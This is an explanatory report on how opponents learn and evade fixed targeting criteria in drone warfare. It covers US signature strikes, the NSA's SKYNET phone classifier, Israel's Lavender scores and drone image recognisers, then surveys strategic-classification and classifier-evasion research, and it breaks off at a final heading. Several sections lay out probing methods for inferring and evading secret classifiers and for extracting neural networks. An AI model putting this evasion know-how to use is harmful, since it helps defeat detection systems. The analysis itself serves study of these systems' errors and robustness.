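# How adversaries exploit fixed targeting criteria in drone warfare

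## What targeting criteria are and where they are used

Targeting criteria are the conditions that a person or object must meet before an armed force selects it for attack. Every force has them, but they matter more than usual in drone warfare because a drone crew can watch a place for hours and then kill someone whose name they do not know, based largely on what that person appears to be doing. Armies now also use software to apply criteria to whole populations, or to whatever passes in front of a camera on the weapon. If a force keeps the same criteria for long enough, opposing fighters can learn what draws an attack and stop doing it. In this report, the operator is the force that uses the criteria or the weapon, and the evader is a fighter or force that changes its behaviour or appearance to avoid meeting the criteria.

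### From a legal category to an observable sign

Under the law of armed conflict, whether a force may attack people depends on what they are and what they do. The Israeli army (IDF) gave the usual version of the rule in a statement to the Guardian, saying that members of organised armed groups and people who directly participate in hostilities are lawful targets. An object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The law presumes that everyone else is a civilian, as Human Rights Watch (2024) stressed in its review of Israel's digital targeting tools.

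Cameras record shapes, heat and movement, and phone networks record which handset connected to which mast, when, and which number it called. Neither records membership or participation, so the operator has to infer the legal category from signs. Most of these signs are proxies, or observable stand-ins for the fact that matters. A proxy is unreliable if either the sign or the fact can occur without the other. A rifle, for example, is a poor proxy for membership of an armed group wherever farmers and shopkeepers own rifles. A phone is also only a proxy for its owner. Human Rights Watch judged mobile phones unreliable for identifying a human target because people in a war zone change numbers and devices at short notice.

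Some signs are much stronger evidence that a person or object is a military target. A crew firing a mortar is taking part in hostilities, and hardly any innocent activity looks the same. A tank is built as a military vehicle, although a decoy can look like one on camera. The weaker the link between a sign and what it is supposed to indicate, the more civilians will show the sign by accident, and the more easily a fighter can drop it and keep fighting.

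Targeting criteria take three main forms. Some are written rules that a person applies to what they see on a screen. Others are scores. Software combines many records of a person's behaviour into a single number, and the operator acts on people whose number is high enough. The third form is an image recogniser carried on the weapon, a program trained on labelled pictures to sort what the camera sees into classes such as "truck" and "not truck". All three are classifiers in the broad sense, meaning procedures, written by hand or learned from data, that sort inputs into classes.

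### Written rules: the signature strike

The best-known written rules are American, and outsiders know only part of them. In Pakistan from about 2008, and later in Yemen, the United States used drones for two kinds of attack. Personality strikes targeted individuals whom the government had identified. Signature strikes targeted unidentified people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, the "signature".

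The US government has never published its list of signatures, the patterns of behaviour it uses to select targets. Reporters and lawyers have pieced one together from officials' remarks, most of them anonymous, and the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller gathered these accounts in a 2013 article in the Journal of International Criminal Justice. The signatures vary widely in how well they indicate that someone is a lawful target. Transporting weapons and handling explosives are among the better indicators. A truck carrying armed men through territory that an al-Qaeda affiliate controls is a weaker one, since many men in rural Yemen travel armed. The weakest are associating with known militants and simply being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, a description that fits most of the male population of some districts.

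Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the New York Times in May 2012 that some State Department officials also thought the CIA's criteria too lax. Men loading a truck with fertiliser might be making a bomb, these officials said, or they might be farmers. Becker and Shane also reported that the administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, arguing that people in such a place, or with a senior al-Qaeda figure, were probably up to no good. But a man killed because of his age and location was then counted as a fighter for the same reasons, so officials could not tell from the record how often the targeting rule was wrong.

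### Scores: the SKYNET analysis of Pakistani phones

Someone has to watch people to apply a written signature, whereas phone records let an operator look for patterns in everyone at once. The most detailed public example is SKYNET, a program that the US signals intelligence service, the National Security Agency (NSA), ran to find couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept (2015) published two NSA presentations about SKYNET from 2012, which the whistleblower Edward Snowden had supplied.

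The NSA's *SKYNET* slides describe an attempt to use a handful of couriers' phones to find other phones that "behave similarly". Analysts compared 80 features of each phone's use and movement, rather than tracing who had called the known couriers. The comparison covered about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. One feature was the number of different phone masts a handset had connected to, which showed that couriers travelled more than most Pakistanis. The second presentation, as The Intercept described it, listed further behaviours of interest, including frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets, overnight trips, visits to airports and taking calls without making any.

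The analysts tested the method using seven phones they knew belonged to couriers. They held out each phone in turn, trained the classifier on the other six, and checked whether it would pick out the missing phone from among 100,000 randomly chosen phones, whose users they assumed were all innocent.

| Term | Meaning | In the SKYNET test |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score at or above which a classifier flags an input | Set at the level where half of the couriers' phones went unflagged |
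| False positive | A civilian or civilian object flagged as a target | An ordinary phone flagged as a courier's |
| False negative | A real target that is not flagged | A courier's phone that the classifier passed over |
| Base rate | The share of real targets in everything searched | Unknown but minute: seven known phones, against 55 million searched |

Lowering the threshold catches more couriers but also flags more ordinary phones, so a false positive rate means little without the corresponding miss rate. The NSA analysts compared methods at a fixed miss rate of 50 per cent. The simplest method, which scored each phone by its closeness to the average profile of known couriers, flagged 20 per cent of ordinary phones. A random forest, which pools the votes of many small decision trees, reduced that to 0.18 per cent. The rate fell to 0.008 per cent after the analysts added phone numbers from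 intelligence reports containing the word "courier" to the training data.

Over 55 million phones, a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent comes to 99,000 phones, and 0.008 per cent comes to 4,400. If Pakistan had, say, 100 couriers' phones in all, the better classifier would have flagged 50 of them and 4,400 others, so about one flagged phone in 89 would have belonged to a courier. When real targets are very rare (a low base rate), even an excellent classifier flags mostly innocent people, and the problem gets worse once the real targets start to evade.

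The figures are also less reliable than their decimal places imply. Half of the seven known phones is only three or four, and 0.008 per cent of the 100,000 phones in a test is eight. The analysts had kept only those extra numbers whose travel patterns looked "interesting", so they partly chose the training examples for the trait the classifier was supposed to discover. On another measure, based on how high each held-back courier ranked, the extra data made the results slightly worse.

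Of the 500 phones in Pakistan that the method scored highest, 21 were already under NSA surveillance. A random selection would be expected to include fewer than one, and the analysts took the result as a sign that they were on the right track. But surveillance is only a proxy for membership. According to The Intercept, the visible part of that list included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service.

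The highest-scoring phone to travel between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan denied belonging to either, and the NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about him or about SKYNET. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once, and that kind of reporting takes a journalist to the same towns as a courier and to some of the same people. The suspicion may not have started with SKYNET, since the slide listed a watch-list number for him and he must already have had a file. But his case shows how a score based on behaviour can be the same for two people whose work takes them to the same places for different reasons.

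The slides don't show that anyone died because of a SKYNET score. The Intercept reported from other leaked documents that the United States often identified drone targets partly through metadata, the records of who called whom, when and from where. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata."

### Scores: Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system links score to strike much more directly, at least according to people who used it. ‘Lavender’ (Abraham, 2024) draws on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said that in earlier wars the army had marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes, and officers had built the case against each one by hand. In this war, they said, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a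 target, regardless of rank, but it did not know who most of the junior members were.

Lavender, which supplied names, rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, identified the technique as positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers start with a small set of confirmed militants and a very large set of people whose status is unknown, and the software rates everyone in the large set by statistical similarity to the small one. Human Rights Watch reached the same view from a 2023 presentation in which an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The full list of features remains secret, but a book by the unit's commander gives examples for a system of this kind,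 such as sharing a chat group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing address often.

According to Abraham's sources, these signs sometimes led Lavender to flag the wrong people, including police officers and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. One source who had worked with the team that trained the system said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, some of them civil defence workers.

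About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. That check works like a written rule with a single condition, applied in addition to the score.

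At its peak the system flagged 37,000 people. If the error rate from the sample held for all of them, about 3,700 were not members of Hamas's military wing, though some of these may have had a loose connection to it. This 10 per cent is a share of the people flagged, whereas the NSA's 0.18 per cent is a share of all the innocent phones in the test, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Measured the NSA's way, 3,700 mistakes in a population of 2.3 million come to about 0.16 per cent, almost the same as SKYNET's first result. Even so, a much larger share of the people SKYNET flagged would be innocent, because couriers were a handful among 55 million phones, while Hamas fighters made up perhaps one or two per cent of Gaza's population.

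The true share of mistakes may well have been higher than a tenth. The checkers tested the sample for "affiliation", and if they understood that word as loosely as the people who had assembled the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. The army also changed the threshold. A senior officer told Abraham that on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number of people flagged depended on where the army set it. A sample drawn at one threshold is a poor guide to the error rate at a lower one, where the people flagged resemble known militants less closely. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) later described officers as apparently content with a probability of 80 per cent.

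The IDF rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or to estimate who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The claim that it does not use AI to identify militants is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, in which the officer described machine learning "for finding new terrorists" and spoke of ranking people and choosing a threshold. The statement about directives is easier to reconcile with the officers' testimony, since an army may require a proper examination on paper and accept 20 seconds in practice. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, cautioned that nobody can fully verify the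 reported claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection.

It has not done so, and the argument continued through 2026. In September, Abraham and Szor (2026) presented *'NAZA'*, a documentary built on the testimony of soldiers who had taken part in the targeting. On 1 October, the army called the film riddled with factual errors and, as Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, again denied that it had let AI select targets. Neither side has released a new error rate.

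A reported cabinet exchange may help explain why the threshold fell. Ben Daniel's sharply critical essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a meeting some 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, the prime minister asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army was reporting 15,000 targets struck. Not all of these were people, and a second system, the Gospel, proposed buildings. But the sequence is consistent with the constant pressure to produce more targets described by the officers Abraham interviewed.

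### Image recognisers, and where a person still decides

Woodcock and Rehak place Lavender at an early stage of the targeting process, where its output feeds into the attack schedules of jets, artillery, drones and ground troops. An image recogniser works in the last seconds or minutes of a drone's flight and relies only on visual signs. It responds to the pattern of light and dark that a vehicle presents to the camera. Paint can change that pattern, which is apparently why some trucks in Ukraine have been painted with stripes.

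How much such drones decide for themselves varies by model, but in most cases a person still picks the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described the usual arrangement in Ukraine as of June 2025. The pilot chooses a target on the screen, the drone stores its image, and the software follows that image for the rest of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Such software did not always follow the target well. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. One Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

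Russian forces were reportedly testing a more autonomous drone, which detects, classifies and selects its own targets and strikes without human authorisation. They were launching 30 to 50 a day, in groups of two to six. Ukraine was testing a larger "mother drone" that, according to its minister for digital transformation, could find and hit targets on its own with the two small drones it carried. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army had used such weapons at scale.

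By September 2026 the capability had spread beyond the two armies at war. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that did so with the help of a map that a person had drawn. So even where the drone makes the final selection, people have already limited which classes of object the recogniser can identify and sometimes where it may search. People also choose the threshold for a score like Lavender's and approve the names, however briefly. In a signature strike, a person applies the rule to the live picture.

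### What makes criteria fixed

Criteria can change and still be usefully called fixed if they change more slowly than the opponent can adapt. Lavender's threshold changed from one day to the next, but according to the officers, this was because commanders wanted more targets, not because fighters had changed their habits.

By that measure, most criteria are fixed most of the time. A fighter can change phones in an afternoon and stop travelling in convoy the next day, but lawyers and commanders have to review a new written rule. Updating a score requires new confirmed cases, which may be very scarce, as the NSA's seven phones show. An image recogniser needs new pictures from the front, retraining, and an update to every drone that carries it. Armies differ in how quickly they manage this. The Institute for the Study of War thought that Ukraine's Delta system, which pools drone video and other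 battlefield data, could give Ukraine an advantage in training its drones, and that Russia would have to build something similar.

Criteria can also become unreliable when nobody is trying to evade them. Changing phones often may have been a meaningful sign in Gaza before the war. But one of Abraham's sources said that once the bombing began, Palestinians changed phones all the time because they lost them or gave them to a friend or a wife.

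## Why a known rule can be gamed

A fighter who knows what draws an attack can keep his habits and risk a strike, or change them and lose time, comfort or fighting power. Computer scientists have studied this choice since 2004 in a field called strategic classification, the theory of classifiers whose subjects change their features, at some loss to themselves, to get the result they want. The field's experiments use emails and phone records rather than targeting data, but the same reasoning applies to targeting. The basic model assumes that the fighter knows the rule exactly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic, and how an opponent learns a secret rule is a separate problem.

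### The operator moves first

Let x stand for the signs a person shows, and let h(x) be 1 if the operator's rule flags that person and 0 if it does not. Changing the signs from x to x' imposes a burden c(x, x'), and escaping the flag is worth v. A flagged fighter finds the x' with h(x') = 0 that has the smallest c(x, x'), and he changes to it if c(x, x') < v. Otherwise he keeps showing x. The operator wants the h that classifies the most people correctly after these changes, which may be quite different from the h that would do best if nobody changed their signs.

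Most of this section draws on *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which is about email spam but lists counter-terrorism and aerial surveillance among the fields with the same problem. One test used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when a simulated spammer who knew the filter could add up to 20 harmless words to each message. A second filter, designed for a spammer who adds as few words as possible to get through, missed only 93.

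That recovery makes the defence look stronger than it was, because the second filter had the spammer's exact costs built into it, while the spammer still assumed he faced the first one. When Dalvi and colleagues ran more rounds, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The words the spammer added to look innocent became signs of spam, so he stopped using them, and then they looked innocent again.

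Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modeled the contest between a spam filter's designer and a spammer as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before replying. The designer is the leader, because a spammer can test messages on a working filter before sending the real ones. Brückner and Scheffer rejected two other models. One assumes the opponent wants only to cause errors, which is too pessimistic because spammers want sales. The other has both sides move at once, and its solution is safe only if the opponent knows nothing about the filter.

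They also trained filters on old emails and tested them on later ones. Their best Stackelberg filter won more often than it lost against each rival. Its advantage was slight in a collection that covered only about three months, and they attributed this to the old and new emails being nearly identical. Opponents need time to adapt, so a rule that ignores them may look good until they do.

Targeting follows the same order, because criteria usually change more slowly than fighters' habits, and fighters can learn from the results of earlier strikes. The two sides' interests also partly overlap. A fighter who stops travelling in convoy to stay alive escapes the rule but moves his men more slowly, and the operator may be fairly content with that.

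*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the model its present form and name. It calls the leader Jury and the follower Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and each person then responds separately, at costs that both sides know. If a change would cost exactly as much as it gains, Contestant does not make it.

### A worked example

Take a rule that adds up three signs and flags anyone who scores 5 or more.

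| Sign | Weight in the rule | Cost to a fighter of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

A fighter who shows all three signs has a score of 7, and escape is worth 4 to him. Dropping only B or only C leaves him at 5, which is still too high. Dropping A brings him down to 4, but he loses as much by dropping it as he gains by escaping. If he drops both B and C, he loses only 3 and his score falls to 3, so he does that and comes out ahead by 1. He still shows A, the sign the operator weighted most heavily.

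The fighter starts with the signs that lower his score the most per unit of effort. B removes 2 points per unit, C removes 1, and A removes 0.75. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves that if people can change their features by degrees, and the total effort is the sum of the effort spent on each feature, they put all their effort into the feature with the best ratio. Here each sign is all or nothing, so the fighter needs the best two.

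Suppose the operator lowers the threshold to catch the fighter. At a threshold of 4, he still escapes as before, but the rule now flags a civilian who innocently shows B and C. At a threshold of 3, the fighter would have to drop both A and B to escape. That would cost him 5, more than escape is worth to him, so he changes nothing and the rule flags him. It also flags the civilian with B and C, and anyone who shows A alone.

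The operator could change the weights instead. Suppose the effort of changing several signs is the sum of the effort each one takes. Hardt and colleagues proved that the operator then loses nothing by weighting each sign by the effort it takes to change, and using the data on who is who only to set the threshold. In the example, the weights would be 4, 1 and 2, and a threshold of 4 would flag everyone who shows A and nobody else.

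| Rule | Fighter's cheapest escape | Result for the fighter | Civilian with B and C | Civilian with A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, threshold 5 | Drop B and C, cost 3 | Escapes | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Original weights, threshold 4 | Drop B and C, cost 3 | Escapes | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Original weights, threshold 3 | Drop A and B, cost 5 | Stays flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
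| Weights equal to costs, threshold 4 | Drop A, cost 4 | Stays flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |

Whether the last rule is the best of the four depends on what A is. If A is carrying a rifle in rural Yemen, the operator has only swapped one group of false positives for another, probably larger one. A good criterion relies on a sign that is both hard for fighters to drop and uncommon among civilians.

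### Cheap signs and costly ones

Hardt and colleagues open with a sign that is easy to manipulate. The number of books in a household is a good predictor of how well the children do at school, so an admissions office might be tempted to count books. Parents who heard about this could fill the attic with books that nobody reads. For a sign that is hard to manipulate, Hardt and colleagues use spam. A message meant to spread malicious software needs a link to that software, so a spammer who deletes the link to get past the filter defeats the purpose of the message.

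Most proxies used in targeting are easy to change without giving up the fight, since a man can drop a phone contact and keep fighting. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) distinguishes features that cause an outcome from those that merely accompany it. When people change a cause, the outcome changes too, whereas a feature that merely accompanies the outcome loses its old connection with it as people adapt. A drone operator who tracks a mortar crew by its phones loses the target when the crew changes them, and the crew can keep firing. If the crew instead stops firing for fear of drones, the operator still loses a target, but the mortar fire has stopped.

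A fighter who expects to die if the rule flags him will accept almost any expense or inconvenience to avoid it, so he mainly rejects disguises that would make it harder to fight. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) includes a version of the model that suits this case. The evader starts from his preferred behaviour and tolerates only a limited departure from it. If every disguise exceeds that limit, he carries on as before.

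Researchers have measured how hard it is for people to change their phone habits, though not among fighters. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya whose phones carried an app that recorded how they used them. The researchers paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits and used the responses to work out how hard each one was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on other people. Texts were easier to change than calls, and simple averages, such as mean call length, were easier to change than complex patterns, such as how much call length varied.

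The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Telling participants how the app made its guess cut the performance of standard models by 23 per cent on average. A model that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change lost about 8 per cent. A fighter has much more at stake than these participants did, so the drop in performance could well be larger in war. The ranking of behaviours by difficulty is more likely to carry over, because it reflects how much of each behaviour one person controls.

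### One sign in place of another

Instead of dropping a sign that the rule counts, the fighter can often replace it with something that does the same work but that the rule does not count. Li and Vorobeychik named this tactic "feature cross-substitution" in an earlier paper, *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*. For example, a spammer can write "cash" instead of "money", and an armed group can send a message by courier instead of phoning.

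Substitution can undo the operator's repair in the worked example. Suppose a fourth sign, D, serves the same purpose as A, switching from A to D costs 1, and the rule gives D no weight. Under the strict threshold of 3, the fighter switches from A to D and drops B, at a total cost of 2. This leaves him with a score of 2, so he is not flagged. The civilian with B and C still is. The operator believed that A was hard to give up, but that is true only for someone who has no substitute for it.

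Earlier models did not account for this because they measured the difficulty of evasion by adding up how far each feature had moved from the value the evader wanted. Li and Vorobeychik instead grouped equivalent features and counted only the one in each group that was easiest for the evader to use. In tests on emails from the energy company Enron, evasion was much easier by this measure, and the difference grew with the number of equivalents.

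They also found that the common practice of keeping only the few features that predict best makes the problem worse. Designers do this because a classifier with too many features tends to learn chance patterns in its training data. But an evader can freely use any feature the designers cut. Once the simulated spammers began to evade, it took more features to keep errors to a minimum.

A partial remedy is to treat all the equivalents as one sign, so that showing either A or D counts. This worked well on the Enron emails and rather poorly on the linguistics list that Dalvi and colleagues had used. The operator has to think of D in advance and watch for it, which means more surveillance, and every civilian who shows D for an innocent reason then counts as well. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that in counter-terrorism, measuring a feature can take large numbers of staff and burden millions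 of people.

An operator can also improve only so much by learning from mistakes. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) represented the possible changes as a graph, where each point is a way of appearing to the classifier and each line is a change someone can make. They proved that any method that picks its rules without randomness can be made to commit about as many mistakes as there are lines at the busiest point, even if a perfect rule exists. More substitutes mean more lines, which can raise the number of mistakes. Choosing rules partly at random can improve on this, which is one reason for an operator to consider it.

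### Where the model fits war badly

The first difficulty is that an operator doesn't know how hard it is for a fighter to change habits, and this differs from one fighter to the next. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, observe that most of the literature assumes both sides know these costs of changing behavior. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) offers a way to choose a rule against a range of possible costs, but its guarantee holds only if the true cost is within that range.

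Past rules also change how much money and effort it takes to game a rule. Alhanouti and colleagues give the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the pandemic. Demand for test tutoring fell, and so did its price, while families spent more on essay coaching. Similarly, an armed group that has built a network of couriers to avoid using phones can send its next message by hand with little extra expense or effort.

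Rough cost estimates may still be good enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian website using approximate costs, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. But they could estimate those costs from how a change would affect a spammer's revenue, and an operator has much less information for estimating fighters' costs.

Knowing exactly how hard it is for an adversary to change its behavior would not always be enough to find the best rule. Hardt and colleagues proved that, in general, even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method can do it in every case. Finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve is also hard in a related sense, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026).

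A second difficulty is that fighters act in groups. Hardt and colleagues assume that each person responds alone. Brückner and Scheffer instead merged all email senders, honest and dishonest, into a single player. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) adds people who imitate their peers, which is closer to how a habit might spread through a militia. But an armed group can also give orders and divide its work. If one man in the worked example shows A and another shows B and C, they score 3 and 4, and the original rule flags neither, though the group has lost only some convenience. In the model, they would be two people who were never worth flagging.

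The standard model's most serious mismatch with drone warfare concerns civilians. The model assumes that everyone responds to the rule, including innocent people, and its best rule depends on that response. Under the threshold of 3, the civilian with B and C could escape by dropping B. If dropping B meant a loss of 1 for him, as it does for the fighter, he would be much better off doing it, and the rule would then catch the fighter and spare the civilian. The strict threshold therefore works in the model, but a real civilian doesn't know that there is a rule, or that B is part of it.

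In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) objected that a spam filter might be accurate only if honest people also rewrote their messages to get past it. In their model, only spammers adapt. That assumption fits war better, and it makes a strict rule look worse, because every civilian caught by the rule's lower threshold remains classified as a target.

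Telling civilians about the rule would not remove the burden it places on them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average amount that deserving people must spend to get the right result. It proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, this burden always rises when an institution makes its rule more accurate by accounting for gaming. It also shows, using American credit scores, that the burden can fall hardest on groups that are already worse off. Deserving borrowers in that case could open another credit account, but a farmer who needs his truck and phone to sell a crop may be unable to give up either, even if he knows they count against him.

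## How an opponent can learn a rule that is kept secret

Even if an operator keeps the targeting criteria secret, an opponent who can see what the system attacks and what it ignores can begin to infer them. The opponent's basic method is the probe, an action taken to see how the system responds. Since 2005, computer scientists have worked out how many probes it takes to evade various kinds of classifier, and the number is sometimes small. This research mainly covered spam filters and image classifiers. A failed probe of a spam filter only gets a message blocked, but a failed probe in war can kill the person who makes it.

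### One threshold, ten answers

Suppose a rule measures one feature on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and flags everything above a secret threshold. An opponent tries 500. If the rule doesn't flag it, the threshold is at least 500, so he tries 750. If the rule flags that, he tries 625. Each test halves the range in which the threshold can lie. After ten tests the range is 1,000 ÷ 2¹⁰, or slightly less than 1, which is about a thousandth of the scale. Ten more tests would narrow it to about a millionth.

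Narrowing a range of width R to a width of r by repeated halving takes log₂(R/r) answers, rounded up. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) points out that no other method does better in the worst case. Halving requires that the prober can set the feature to any value and see every answer, that the answer depends only on that feature, and that the rule stays the same throughout.

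### Rules that combine several signs

Most criteria involve more than one feature. Lowd and Meek studied linear rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. They gave the prober one example that the rule flags and one that it doesn't, and let him test anything else he wanted.

If the features vary by degree, the prober starts with the flagged example and changes its features one at a time to match the unflagged one. When the answer flips, he knows that the last feature he changed matters. He adjusts that feature until the example sits on the boundary between flagged and unflagged, then moves each of the other features in turn to see how far it has to go before the answer flips again. The shorter the distance, the more weight the rule gives that feature. Once he has rough weights for all the features, he picks the one that lowers his score most for the least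 effort. The number of probes grows polynomially with the number of features, so doubling the features multiplies the number of probes by a roughly fixed factor.

Signs that are either present or absent are harder to work out. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a particular sign can ever affect the result is NP-hard. But the evader doesn't need to know which signs matter. He can start from an example that isn't flagged and restore the things he would like to keep, one at a time, undoing any step that brings the flag back. He also tries replacing two of his remaining changes with a single different one. If he minds every change equally, he ends up making at most twice the minimum number needed to avoid the flag.

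The earlier worked example shows how little a fighter has to learn to avoid being flagged. The rule gave sign A a weight of 3 and signs B and C a weight of 2 each, and flagged anyone who scored 5 or more. A fighter who doesn't know the rule starts by showing no signs. He restores A and isn't flagged. He adds B and is flagged, so he replaces B with C and is flagged again. After three probes he keeps A and gives up B and C, which happens to be the lowest-cost way to avoid being flagged. Had he restored B first, he would have ended up keeping B and C and giving up A, at a cost of 4 instead of 3. Either way he can't discover the weights, because a rule with weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 3 would give the same result for every possible probe.

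Lowd and Meek tested the method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could change only the words in his two starting emails and those on a list of between 1,000 and 23,000 words. More than half the time, he found a disguise that altered the email at most 17 per cent more than necessary, and the worst altered it 50 per cent more. The median number of test messages he needed ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list, and one search took almost 6.5 million. In 16 per cent of the runs against one filter and 28 per cent against the other, he never found a first word that mattered. Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected a spammer with some knowledge of the field to need far fewer messages.

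### Finding one gap instead of the whole boundary

Nelson and colleagues asked whether the prober could evade a classifier without learning its weights. They considered classifiers that divide all possible examples into two regions, one of which is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These classifiers include linear rules and many systems that flag anything too far from normal.

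If the flagged region is convex and the evader's total effort is the sum of his efforts on each feature, he needs to test only the extreme options at any given level of effort. Each of these puts all the effort into changing one feature in one direction, so D features give 2D options. If the rule flags them all, it also flags every mixture of changes within that level of effort, because the region is convex, and he has to try a higher level. If one gets through, he tries a lower level. With 20 features, and the minimum effort needed to escape known to be between 1 and 100 units, six rounds bring him to within 10 per cent of that minimum. That takes at most 240 tests, and Nelson and colleagues also give a version that needs fewer.

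The number of probes needed to recover the whole boundary of a convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features, according to *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, a longer version of the work by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010). So a rule that is practically impossible to reconstruct can still be easy to evade.

This guarantee doesn't cover image recognisers, whose boundaries are irregular. Researchers who could see only a classifier's final decisions have still found altered images that fool it. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first method needed more than 100,000 probes for a single image, and that later methods cut that number by a factor of ten to a thousand.

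Others have tried to copy the network itself from its decisions. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presented a method whose running time was supposed to grow only polynomially with the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a gap in the argument. The method measures each unit of the network at the point where it switches on or off, but in deeper networks some units almost never switch, and finding inputs that make them do so can take exponentially many probes. Ito and colleagues avoided this problem by working out the effect of such units from the next layer. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made extraction several orders of magnitude faster, on networks that are tiny by current standards. An evader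 who wants to hide one truck has little reason to attempt this.

### Learning from decisions already made

In all these methods, the prober chooses what to test. Lowd and Meek left open how much he could learn just by watching. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) gives a broad answer for an opponent who has a record of past decisions.

In their argument, the operator picks a classifier from a family of rules, using a learning method that can find nearly the best rule in the family from a reasonable number of examples. The opponent collects cases of the same kind, each with the operator's decision attached, and runs the same method on them. The operator was trying to match the truth, and perhaps no rule in the family matches it exactly. But the opponent only has to match the operator's classifier, which belongs to the family, so he knows that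 a perfect fit exists. With enough cases, he can match it as closely as he likes. An opponent can therefore efficiently copy any classifier that an operator can efficiently learn, including its mistakes.

Vorobeychik and Li tested this on the Enron emails with two common learning methods. The more effective method also produced better copies, so an operator who adopts a better method may also help the opponent.

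However, "close" here means close on average over ordinary cases, which is a weak guarantee when flags are rare. The best version of the NSA's SKYNET classifier flagged 0.008 per cent of ordinary phones. A copy that never flagged anyone would match it on 99.992 per cent of those phones but would be useless to a courier. He would have to learn the classifier's decisions on about 12,500 ordinary phones, on average, to find one that was flagged, and the NSA does not tell people how their phones were classified. The result matters most for systems that make frequent, public decisions.

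### Carnival Booth

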